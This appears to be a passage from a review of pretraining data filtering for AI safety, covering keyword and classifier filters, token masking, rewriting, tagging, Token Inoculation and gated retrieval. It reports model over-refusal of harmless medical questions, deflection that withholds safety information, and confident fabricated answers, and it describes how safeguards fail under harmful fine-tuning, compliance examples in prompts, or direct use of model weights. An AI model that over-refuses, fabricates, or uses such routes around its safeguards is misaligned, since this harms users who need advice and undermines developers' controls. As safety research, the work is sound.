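On the harder test, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they beat guessing by roughly half as much as the unfiltered model did. The knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

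The researchers report that they observed no loss of unrelated abilities, and the averages mostly support this. The strictest filter lowered the average by about half a point. The higher averages in the last two rows come largely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so they are poor evidence that filtering made the models better.

The general tests are less informative about biology. One of them, MMLU, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers' main results give one MMLU score for subjects outside biology and another for high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because these subjects overlap with the knowledge they wanted to remove. So neither score shows how much harmless knowledge about viruses the models lost.

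### The documents that went

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* prints two randomly chosen documents from each of six sources. All twelve come from the final part of the training data, and both stages of the filter had rejected them.

| Source | Removed documents |
|---|---|
| Research papers | A review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease; a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients |
| General web | A report on immune cells and lung transplants; a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 |
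| Wikipedia | An entry on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short; an entry on combining antibiotics |
| Question-and-answer sites | A question about sequencing single cells; a question about protecting software from reverse engineering |
| Instruction examples | Sentences to translate into French, one of them about drought monitoring; a summary exercise based on a popular article about deadly viruses |
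| Science questions and answers | A question about proteins and prostate cancer; a question about improving amoxicillin against resistant bacteria |

None of the twelve looks useful to someone who wanted to make a weapon. The researchers may still have been right to remove some of them by their own standard, because they were targeting a broad area of biology and medicine. Removing the documents about the basketball tournament, the oil prices and the software question was plainly a mistake. The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and they conclude that "our filters likely have high false-positive rates". They name non-technical text about the COVID-19 pandemic as a common source of false positives.

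Twelve documents are too few to give an error rate, and two from each source is not a representative sample, since most of the removed documents were research papers and general web pages. But the researchers' settings suggest how large the problem might be. They set the classifier to reject a document if it rated any part of the text more than 1.05% likely to be harmful. They also trained a model with the threshold at 50%, but left that model out of their main tests. At that threshold, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the main web text, while the blocklist on its own removed 8.42%. So by the classifier's own estimate, about eight in nine of the documents that the blocklist removed, about 30 million, were more likely to be harmless than not.

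The classifier also makes mistakes, and the researchers did not measure the filter's accuracy on the web text itself. The model with the 50% threshold would be worth testing. If it has nearly as little knowledge of the unwanted topics as the other models, most of the deletions were unnecessary.

Only one of the four invented documents, the textbook passage on a dangerous bacterium, would be at serious risk from this filter. A sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and "immunosuppressive therapies", terms that doctors and public health officials use as much as anyone planning harm. The station report would probably pass because its hazard is chemical. A filter for chemical weapons would presumably catch it, along with emergency guidance about the same substances.

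Some newer methods do more damage when they misclassify a harmless document. *DETER* (2026) describes one that removes medical text from pretraining and also trains the model to do badly on part of that text. If a harmless document is included in that part by mistake, the model first loses the document and then learns to perform worse on similar text. The paper does not establish how much damage such errors do.

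### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of finding it:

- A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples.
- A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful.
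- A comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on harmful documents. If the specialised model predicts a text much better, the text is probably harmful.
- The same comparison, except that the specialised model has harmful documents in its prompt instead of its training.
- A very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words.
- A list of dangerous names, with a score for how densely they occur in a document.

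They had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude wrote the harmless documents by answering exam questions in chemistry and biology, and a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions about weapons-related science. The prompted model scored highest on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned model came second with 0.94.

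Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used the small fine-tuned model as their main filter. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one model in each pair on filtered data and the other on the same amount of unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on the weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Performance on the tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

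Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Each question has four possible answers, so a model should get 25% by guessing, and they measured the fall against only the part of the score above 25%.

score above chance before filtering = 33.7 − 25 = 8.7

score above chance after filtering = 30.8 − 25 = 5.8

reduction = (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

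This is a reasonable way to report the result, because a model cannot be expected to score below chance, but it makes a small change look large when the original score was close to chance. If the model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, a score of 33.7% means that it knew about 12% of the answers. A score of 30.8% means that it knew about 8%, so the filter removed a third of what it had known. The estimate is also imprecise. If each score were off by 0.4 points, in opposite directions, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. By the same measure, the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the multiple-choice score by 42%, although the models and questions were different.

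The classifier with the best F1 did not make the best filter. A model trained on data filtered in two steps, using both the prompted model and the fine-tuned one, did slightly better on the weapons-related questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the generated documents, and that harm may be hard to define in a prompt.

The generated documents also included nothing obviously similar to news reports or warnings. Harmless examples answered ordinary science questions, and harmful examples answered questions about weapons-related science. A classifier could tell these apart largely by subject, so its F1 score would not measure how it handled a report of a gas attack or a leaflet about household poisons. A developer who wants to keep such documents has to include them in the test set.

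Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged web text and found they matched what the filter was supposed to remove. But when they made the filter stricter, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. Poison control and outbreak advice are probably even closer to the target than those subjects in general.

### Recognising abuse after training without it

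Removing harmful text can also make a model worse at recognising harm. The best-known evidence comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. They used Perspective, a comment-scoring service, to rate each document's toxicity, and removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold. They also tried removing the lowest-scoring documents instead.

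They then measured how often each model produced toxic text and, after further training on labelled examples, how well it recognised toxic text. The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
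| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering made the models much less likely to produce abuse and seemed to weaken their ability to recognize it only slightly, though the effect on recognition varied a great deal between tests. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two of the four recognition tests. On the hardest test, which uses examples written to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, a loss that a developer running only the easier tests would have missed.

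Models trained with toxic text filtered out also answered general questions less well, by 2.7% on average with the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues note that this may simply be because the models had less text to learn from. They recommend that developers who need a model to detect abuse instead remove some of the least toxic text and rely on later training to stop the model from producing abuse.

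These models are small and old. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied the same question but paid more attention to what happens after pretraining. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained each model twice to reduce the influence of chance.

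Detection of toxic text kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose, but general knowledge changed little. With the total amount of training held constant, the MMLU score rose from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%.

The models trained on more 4chan text produced more abuse, but attempts to stop the abuse worked better on them. One such attempt is steering, in which a developer finds the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations the other way while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote in response to one set of prompts.

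| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. Weak steering is therefore the more useful comparison. Under weak steering, the 4chan model produced less abuse than the other model did under strong steering, and its ability to predict ordinary text declined much less.

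With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the data. It rose above that share but stayed lower than in the model trained without 4chan. With the two kinds of further training the researchers tried, toxicity on the same prompts was lowest at 15%. They say developers would have to find the right amount by experiment, and they do not recommend anything like 25%.

Li and colleagues explain the results by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts must share. If each concept *i* corresponds to a direction *v*ᵢ of length one, they define its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

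entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

An entanglement value of 0 means that a concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it fully shares a direction with other concepts. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples separated them. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little abuse will represent toxicity in a direction that also carries other concepts, so pushing against that direction will damage them. Probes of the larger models' activations gave this some support, as they identified toxic text slightly better in the model trained on the most 4chan text.

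Neither study measured the effect of topical text on its own. Li and colleagues added actual abuse rather than reports about it. They also treated C4 as almost free of toxic text, but Mendu and her colleagues estimated that about 2% of its pages are toxic and 7% topical. The "clean" models may therefore have learned a good deal about abuse from journalism. Longpre and colleagues removed whatever Perspective scored highly, which would have included some replies to hate speech and some reporting. Deleting those documents may have caused part of the loss in recognition, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of deleting abuse. A developer who deleted all the abuse and kept all the reporting might see a much smaller loss.

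### Recognition, refusal and advice

These results don't apply directly to weapons or poisons. Abuse takes many forms, and people keep inventing new ones to get past moderators, so a model probably needs many examples to recognise it. A dangerous technical request is often easier to identify. A model can learn from a single sentence in a news report that a substance is a nerve agent, and that may be enough for it to refuse to help produce the substance, even if it doesn't know how to make it.

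*Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence for this distinction. The researchers tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from a project by Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Both had then been trained to behave as assistants. When attackers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, the filtered one resisted only slightly better. When a prompt included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered one was on average considerably more susceptible. Filtering had protected the biology models much better, because persuading a model to help does not give it knowledge it lacks. The models were small, and the researchers warn against assuming that the result holds for the largest ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than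 on narrower kinds of behaviour.

A model that has never read about a subject might fail to notice that a question about it is dangerous. This is mainly a problem when the user supplies the missing facts in the prompt or the model can search the web, because otherwise the model couldn't answer the question well. Developers can also teach refusal separately, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that this remains possible after filtering.

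Advice is different because it depends on the technical facts themselves. The fact that a product is poisonous is enough for a model to refuse to help a poisoner. Helping a parent whose child has swallowed the product also requires information about how serious the exposure is, which symptoms to expect and which popular remedies would make things worse. If filtering removes weapons knowledge effectively because few documents contain it, it may be just as effective at removing the facts a parent needs, which sometimes come from the same documents. So for technical subjects, the main drawback of deletion is probably that the model will give worse advice, which the experiments on toxic text did not measure.

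### Knowledge that general benchmarks barely test

At least six kinds of practical safety knowledge are at risk.

| Knowledge | A question that needs it | Why a filter might remove the source |
|---|---|---|
| First aid | How should I help someone who has breathed in fumes? | It describes what toxic gases do to the body |
| Poison control | Does a child who swallowed this need to go to hospital? | It lists poisons and their symptoms |
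| Laboratory safety | Which of these chemicals should I store apart? | It names combinations that react dangerously |
| Outbreak advice | How long should I stay away from my grandmother? | It discusses a dangerous germ and how it spreads |
| Suicide prevention | What should I say to a friend who talks about dying? | It discusses suicide in detail |
| Fraud awareness | Is this message really from my bank? | It explains how a common scam works |

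A general benchmark can miss the loss of any of these because it averages over many subjects. MMLU has 57. Suppose a filter removed everything a model knew about one of them, and its score on that subject fell from 45% to 25%. If every subject counted equally, the overall MMLU score would fall by 20 / 57, or about 0.35 percentage points. In an average of four tests, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the drop would be less than 0.1 points. The filtered models in that paper differ by far more than that, so nobody could distinguish such a loss from chance. MMLU does include medical questions, but they come from exams for students and professionals and seldom cover what a worried parent would ask.

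The loss from filtering can be narrow, as it was for ESM3-open, a protein language model that learns from the sequences of building blocks in proteins rather than from words. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), its developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data. The model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse on other proteins. The developers intended the loss on viral proteins, but people who study viruses to treat them also need those predictions. The same paper cites experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. If that trend continues, both the protection and the loss will grow with model size.

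Much safety knowledge is so common that a filter probably won't erase it. Thousands of pages include the advice to call an emergency number, and deleting a tenth of them would change very little. Models can also learn about a subject from documents that were not chosen for it. When Longpre and colleagues removed PubMed, a collection of biomedical research, from another training corpus, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%. Removing general web pages instead lowered the same scores by 4.6%, but the web pages made up 27% of the corpus and PubMed only 15%, so the amounts removed were not equal.

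The losses should therefore be greatest for advice that few pages contain, such as how to treat a rare poisoning or clean up a spill of an unusual laboratory chemical. Losses might also be large in languages with little text on the web, where one health ministry's leaflet may be the only good source. People who ask about these topics or in these languages have the fewest other sources to turn to if the model's answer is wrong.

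*HandsOnAid* (2026) tested such knowledge in a small model, Gemma 2B, used as an offline first-aid assistant on a phone. Fine-tuning on a set of first-aid questions and answers raised the model's average score by more than a point, but the best version still scored only 2.51 out of 5. An audit suggested that the fine-tuning data did not cover all the necessary subjects, although the paper does not establish that this was the only cause of the low score. The result suggests that a small model cannot work out missing first-aid knowledge from general principles.

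*ChEmREF* (2025) tested six language models on emergencies involving 1,035 hazardous chemicals. When recommendations involved numbers, the models often left them out or made them much too high, and the paper concludes that the models lacked critical knowledge. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. Emergency crews in the United States usually get this information from a government guidebook that lists dangerous chemicals and what to do about them, and a blocklist of chemical names would probably flag every page of it.

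For suicide prevention, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark for high-risk conversations about mental health. *IatroBench* (2026) covers medical questions more broadly and scores harmful omissions separately from harmful statements, so it records failures that a test counting only harmful statements would miss. Llama 4 scored poorly on omissions in all ten preserved answers from a pilot test, in nine of them because it deflected the question without giving the user the information needed to act safely.

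*IatroBench* measures what a model withholds, and withholding usually results from post-training. A model trained on filtered data would fail because it never learned the answer. The user is no better off either way, but the developer needs to know the cause. The developer can check by putting a reliable leaflet in the prompt and asking again. If the model then answers well, it probably lacked the knowledge, whereas a model trained to avoid the subject will likely keep avoiding it.

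### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how much safety knowledge a model loses when a developer deletes topical text and nothing else. The studies described here removed toxic text, a whole area of science, or whatever a classifier flagged. The tests of first aid and chemical emergencies compared existing models without varying their pretraining data.

The experiment would be fairly easy to design. A developer would label a corpus by purpose and detail, then train one model with only the toxic text removed and another with both the toxic and topical text removed. Unrelated text would replace the removed text so that both models trained on the same amount. The developer would then ask both models the same questions on all six subjects, including some about rare hazards. A third model, trained without the operational detail but with the rest of the topical text,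 would show whether a model can still give the advice when less text is removed.

The tests would have to be larger than some existing ones, such as *HandsOnAid*, which used 41 questions. If each answer counted as right or wrong, a score near 50% on 41 questions would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about three points for 1,000. A filter could do real damage to a model's first-aid knowledge without visibly changing its score on the smaller test.

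A cheaper test is already possible because the filtered and unfiltered models from the biology filter study are both public. Anyone can ask them about outbreaks, vaccines and infections, though multiple-choice questions would work best because these are base models. The comparison could not isolate the effect of removing news and lessons, since the filter also removed research papers, but it would show whether removing 8% of a corpus had harmed the public health knowledge closest to what the filter targeted.

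While they wait for such evidence, developers of closed models have one way to limit what users lose. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests offering the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. This would suit a hospital or a research laboratory, but it would do little for the parents the poison leaflet was written for, because they would be using the public version.

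## Keeping the documents while changing what is learned from them

Deleting a document also removes the parts of it that nobody objected to. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an attempt to keep medical knowledge out of a language model. The document classifier flagged 18% of the web pages in the corpus, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so deleting the pages removed a lot of harmless text. It also left some medical text behind, because most of the pages that the classifier passed contained at least a few medical words.

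A developer can instead mask the dangerous words, rewrite the page, tag it, or store it outside the model for trusted users to look up.

### Masking single tokens

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show whether a filter had removed any weapons skills. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but as much biology as before. A classifier labelled each token in the corpus as "forget" (medical) or "retain", and training treated the two differently.

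In the simpler version, loss masking, the procedure multiplies the penalty for each token by a number *m*, which is 0 for forget tokens and 1 for all others:

loss = Σ *m* × (−log p(actual token | all earlier tokens))

The sum runs over all the tokens in the text. Suppose the station report contains "The gas was" followed by the name of the substance, and the penalties for these four tokens are 1.2, 2.0, 0.7 and 4.6. In ordinary training the total is 8.5, and more than half of it comes from the name. Masking leaves out the name's penalty, so the total is 3.9 and the model gets no reward for learning to predict the name.

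The name still appears in the model's input, as one of the earlier tokens used to predict the words that follow, so the model may learn something about the substance from the surrounding text. In the stricter version, removal, the developer also replaces every forget token with a placeholder. This keeps the name out of the input but leaves gaps in the sentences the model learns from.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a token like "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One version of Claude described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. The researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, leaving 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly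 activated at least two of these. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, and repeated this until nothing changed. This extension lets the filter catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

Running this on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier, which reads text in both directions, reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages. That score measures agreement with the automatic labels, which the researchers admit are noisy.

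A developer who has only labelled whole documents or sentences could still use the method, because token classifiers trained on those labels made only slightly worse filters. Random errors in the labels did much more damage. Lowering the threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it somewhat reduced the model's general performance. Filtering was about ten times less effective when the researchers waited until 40% of the way through training to start it.

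### How much medicine the models lost

The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

For the largest model, removing tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one after less than 1/7,000 of the training. Filtering documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

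These figures make the difference look larger than most other scales would, because a language model's loss falls slowly as computation increases. If, for example, loss were proportional to computation to the power of −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 19% higher. The researchers also point out that loss on medical text overstates the effectiveness of a method that works by switching off that loss, so they tested the models with questions as well.

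On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject nearest to medicine, but not in other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, the researchers varied how much text each filter removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering always reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

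When the models lacked the knowledge to answer a question, they gave wrong answers instead of admitting they didn't know. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the loss-masked model answered that a cold involves temperatures below 0°C. A bigger model might make more plausible mistakes, which could be worse for a parent who believed them. A developer who removes a subject should therefore also train the model to decline questions about it.

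### What survives in a news report

One of the labelled documents printed in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* is a short news item about leishmaniasis in Syria. In it, a World Health Organization official says that cases have increased and blames the spread on poor waste and hygiene management caused by the war. The item also explains that sand fly bites transmit the disease and that skin sores are its characteristic sign.

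The researchers' definition of medicine includes diseases and symptoms but excludes public health and epidemiology. A filter that followed it exactly would remove the name of the disease, the skin sores and probably the sand fly, but would leave the rise in cases, the official's statement, the war and the uncollected rubbish. The model would still learn most of the news, but not the sentence that a traveller to the region most needs.

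Masking would damage the station report less. A filter for chemical weapons would mask the substance and the method, which few readers need, and the model would still learn about the panic, the injuries and the trial. But masking would ruin the poison leaflet, because its warning is useless without the two product names.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Earlier work on toxic text suggested that a model has to have learned about a harm to refuse it well. The researchers tested whether this also holds for a technical subject. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on health questions that people often type into search engines, each paired with a one-sentence refusal, and on ordinary requests with normal answers. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and repeated the whole experiment three times with different random seeds.

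| Pretraining | New health questions | New ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model did | No notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model did | No refusals |
| Document filtering | Refused only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Refused nearly as often as health questions |

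The model trained with token removal learned the rule best, although it had the least medical knowledge. The model trained with document filtering barely learned the rule and refused many requests unrelated to health. It did better in a variant where the models produced a single refusal token instead of a sentence, so the form of the refusal may partly explain its poor result.

The researchers suggest that refusing questions about a subject missing from the training data is easier than recognising abuse, because the model only has to separate words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. Abuse mostly consists of common words, which the model will have seen in other contexts even if the corpus was carefully filtered. This might also explain the trouble with document filtering, which leaves medical words scattered through the remaining pages and so makes familiar and unfamiliar words harder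 to tell apart.

If they are right, the method has a serious limit, because a model that recognises a subject by its unfamiliarity will have trouble distinguishing equally unfamiliar topics within it. The researchers tested this by training probes to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones, although all the models could separate medical from non-medical text about equally well.

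A developer could therefore use token removal to make a model refuse all questions about a class of poisons, but probably not to make it refuse a poisoner while still answering a parent who asks about the same poisons. Someone has to make that distinction before training, when choosing which tokens to remove.

### Rewriting the page

Rewriting can preserve advice that masking would cut. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried rewriting on a large scale in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little harmful content as possible. They then treated each page according to its score.

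Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 in a dozen formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, producing more than 100 billion tokens of text. Its instructions were to put a disclaimer before sensitive ideas, explain why they are sensitive, and make each sentence safe when read alone. The last instruction is probably the most useful, because models readily ignore disclaimers in their training data. It has much the same effect as putting a denial within the sentence.

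The researchers used pages scoring 4 or 5 to make two other datasets. The refusal data consists of dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request based on a page and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The researchers gave the speakers varied names and occupations so that the model being trained would not tie the lesson to one format. For the moral-education data, a model turned these dialogues into articles like those on educational websites.

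They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations, gave them all the same safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Such fine-tuning is harmless in itself but tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
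|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scoring 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal data | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral-education data | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model more compliant than training on everything. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen anything unsafe, but the safe pages also covered fewer subjects, which may have contributed. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the compliance rate by 10.2 percentage points, adding the refusal data lowered it by a further 8.5, and adding the moral-education data lowered it by another 5.1. They describe the gain from the moral-education data as the largest, but it is the smallest by their figures. It might have been larger if they had added that data first, since each gain was measured on top of the earlier ones.

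The models did about as well on general tests as those trained on unfiltered text. The paper is inconsistent about whether they refused too much. The introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but a test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found none.

These figures measure willingness to comply, not knowledge. The rewriting was meant to preserve the information on the page, so a lecture based on the station report could teach the method as well as the original did. For a weapons-related page, the instructions would have to list the facts to leave out, and someone would have to check that the rewriting model omitted them.

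The rewriting model can also change facts that should stay the same. In a printed example, the original page is a picture gallery's entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The model turns it into a conversation in which a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees. The opening explains gently that lynching was connected to racism, but it mentions neither the town nor the year. The model also added the trees, which aren't in the original caption. An invented detail like this does little harm in a history lesson, but in a leaflet on treating poisoning it could change the treatment.

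### Tags that describe the text

Tagging leaves the text alone and adds a label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with models of 124 million parameters, using a method called conditional training. A classifier scored each sentence in the corpus for toxicity, and the researchers put one marker in front of acceptable sentences and another in front of toxic ones. The model therefore learned two patterns at once:

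p(sentence | good marker) and p(sentence | bad marker)

The researchers had the model generate text starting from the good marker. This cut the average toxicity score of its output about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model matched an ordinary one on language tests. Filtering out the toxic documents was the second-best method. Tagging single sentences worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, and tagging throughout pretraining worked better than starting near the end.

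These results probably differ from negation neglect because the developer supplies the good marker every time in conditional training, while a user's question comes without a label. The goals also differ, since steering a model away from abusive language does not require it to disbelieve anything it has read.

The method did not make the models safe. Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts designed to provoke toxic output and improve them over ten rounds. The tagged model's responses were much less toxic than an ordinary model's, but their toxicity was still rising in the last round. In a similar experiment with computer code, tagged models wrote working programs less often than ordinary ones.

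Maini and colleagues instead scattered a warning token at random through unsafe passages, so that it made up about 5% of the text, and let the model learn to predict it. As the finished model writes an answer, the procedure compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half that seem most likely to lead to a warning token. Adding this method reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 20.0% to about 8%. The share was about 30% when they introduced the token only during later fine-tuning.

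Both methods depend on the accuracy of the classifier that assigns the tags, and classifiers often mistake reporting for abuse. If a classifier tags a sentence in which a reporter quotes a bigot, the model will learn to avoid quoting bigots, even in a news summary. This does less damage than deleting the sentence, because the model still learns from it and the developer can change how the tags affect the model's answers without retraining from scratch.

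### A marker that keeps knowledge in reserve

In July 2026 Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, used a tag to control access to knowledge. Their method, Token Inoculation, adapts inoculation prompting by using a marker in place of the prompt that asks for bad behaviour. It has three steps:

- The developer continues training an existing model on text about a hazardous subject and puts a special marker in front of the hazardous sentences. The model is not trained to predict the marker itself.
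- The developer fine-tunes the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker placed just before each correct answer. The model also sees 500 of the same questions without the marker, each followed by a refusal, along with ordinary questions and answers.
- The provider leaves the marker out when serving the public, so the model refuses.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

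| Model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge, biology and virology |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Trained only to refuse | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

The model trained only to refuse had the same refusal examples but no hazardous answers. It refused 97 of the 166 harmless virology questions, while the model trained with Token Inoculation refused 33. When the models had to write their own replies instead of choosing from answer options, the Token Inoculation model refused 88% of the hazardous questions but also 30% of the virology ones.

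Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it has to withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the second step from 30% to 100%. Models that ended up with more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at confining their refusals to hazardous questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs.

This appears to contradict the finding that the model with the least medicine was the easiest to train to refuse medical questions. But that experiment required the models to refuse an entire subject, while Token Inoculation requires them to refuse one part of a subject and answer the rest. A model can refuse a whole subject by detecting unfamiliar words, but it needs to understand both parts of a subject to refuse only one. This is consistent with token-filtered models having trouble telling one branch of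 medicine from another. A developer should consider removing a subject from the training data if nobody should get answers on it, but has a reason to keep it if students should get answers and attackers should get refusals.

The knowledge stays intact behind the marker, as a further test on the same model showed.

| How the provider serves the model | Hazardous questions correct | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless virology questions refused |
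|---|---|---|---|
| Without the marker | 10.1% | 86.3% | 25.3% |
| Provider puts the marker before the answer | 80.4% | 0% | 0% |
| User types the marker in the question | 8.2% | 88.8% | 38.0% |

With the marker in place, the model answered hazardous questions as well as the original did. A provider could therefore give a vetted vaccine laboratory full answers from the same model that refuses the public. Typing the marker doesn't help an attacker, because the model has learned to respond to it only at the start of its own answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of general-knowledge questions when the user typed the marker. Lee and colleagues recommend that providers prevent users from sending it.

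The protection depends on the provider's control of the model. Anyone with the weights could put the marker in the right place and recover the knowledge without further training, so Lee and colleagues propose the method only for models that stay on the provider's servers. Even there, a prompt that got past the refusals would give access to everything the model knows, as with any model that relies on refusals.

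The sentence scoring is also crude. Lee and colleagues placed each sentence on a scale between laboratory manipulation, defined by a list of technical keywords, and clinical medicine, defined by words such as "symptom", "outbreak" and "public health". Most warnings and news reports would land at the clinical end and correctly go unmarked, but textbook sentences would be wrongly marked more often. In a printed example about a common virus, the marker is applied to a sentence about which immune cells keep the infection under control, which students learn in any immunology course. Mistakes like this may explain some of the refusals of harmless questions.

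Lee and colleagues got their best multiple-choice results with a threshold that marked about 40% of the sentences in the hazardous text. Marking more made the model refuse or miss more virology questions, while marking fewer let it answer more hazardous questions. When they used fine-tuning without marking, the model still got 37% of the hazardous questions right.

### Looking the documents up

With gated retrieval, the developer leaves the hazardous documents out of training and keeps them in a searchable library. The system checks who is asking each question. For a trusted user, such as a hospital toxicologist, it searches the library and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. For everyone else, the model answers from what it learned in training or declines to answer.

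This arrangement is especially useful for warnings, because models take account of a denial much better in the prompt than in training data. The developer can also correct or withdraw a document without retraining the model, and can record who has looked at it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites the finding from *Deep Ignorance* that document filtering fails to protect a model when an attacker supplies the missing information in the prompt. This suggests that a model can use knowledge it was never trained on, which would also help legitimate users. But token-filtered models almost always misused medical words, even when the prompt contained them, so a model can know too little of a subject to understand what it reads. The models in that experiment were small, and larger ones may cope better. A developer planning to use retrieval should still leave enough basic chemistry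 and biology in the training data for the model to follow a specialist document.

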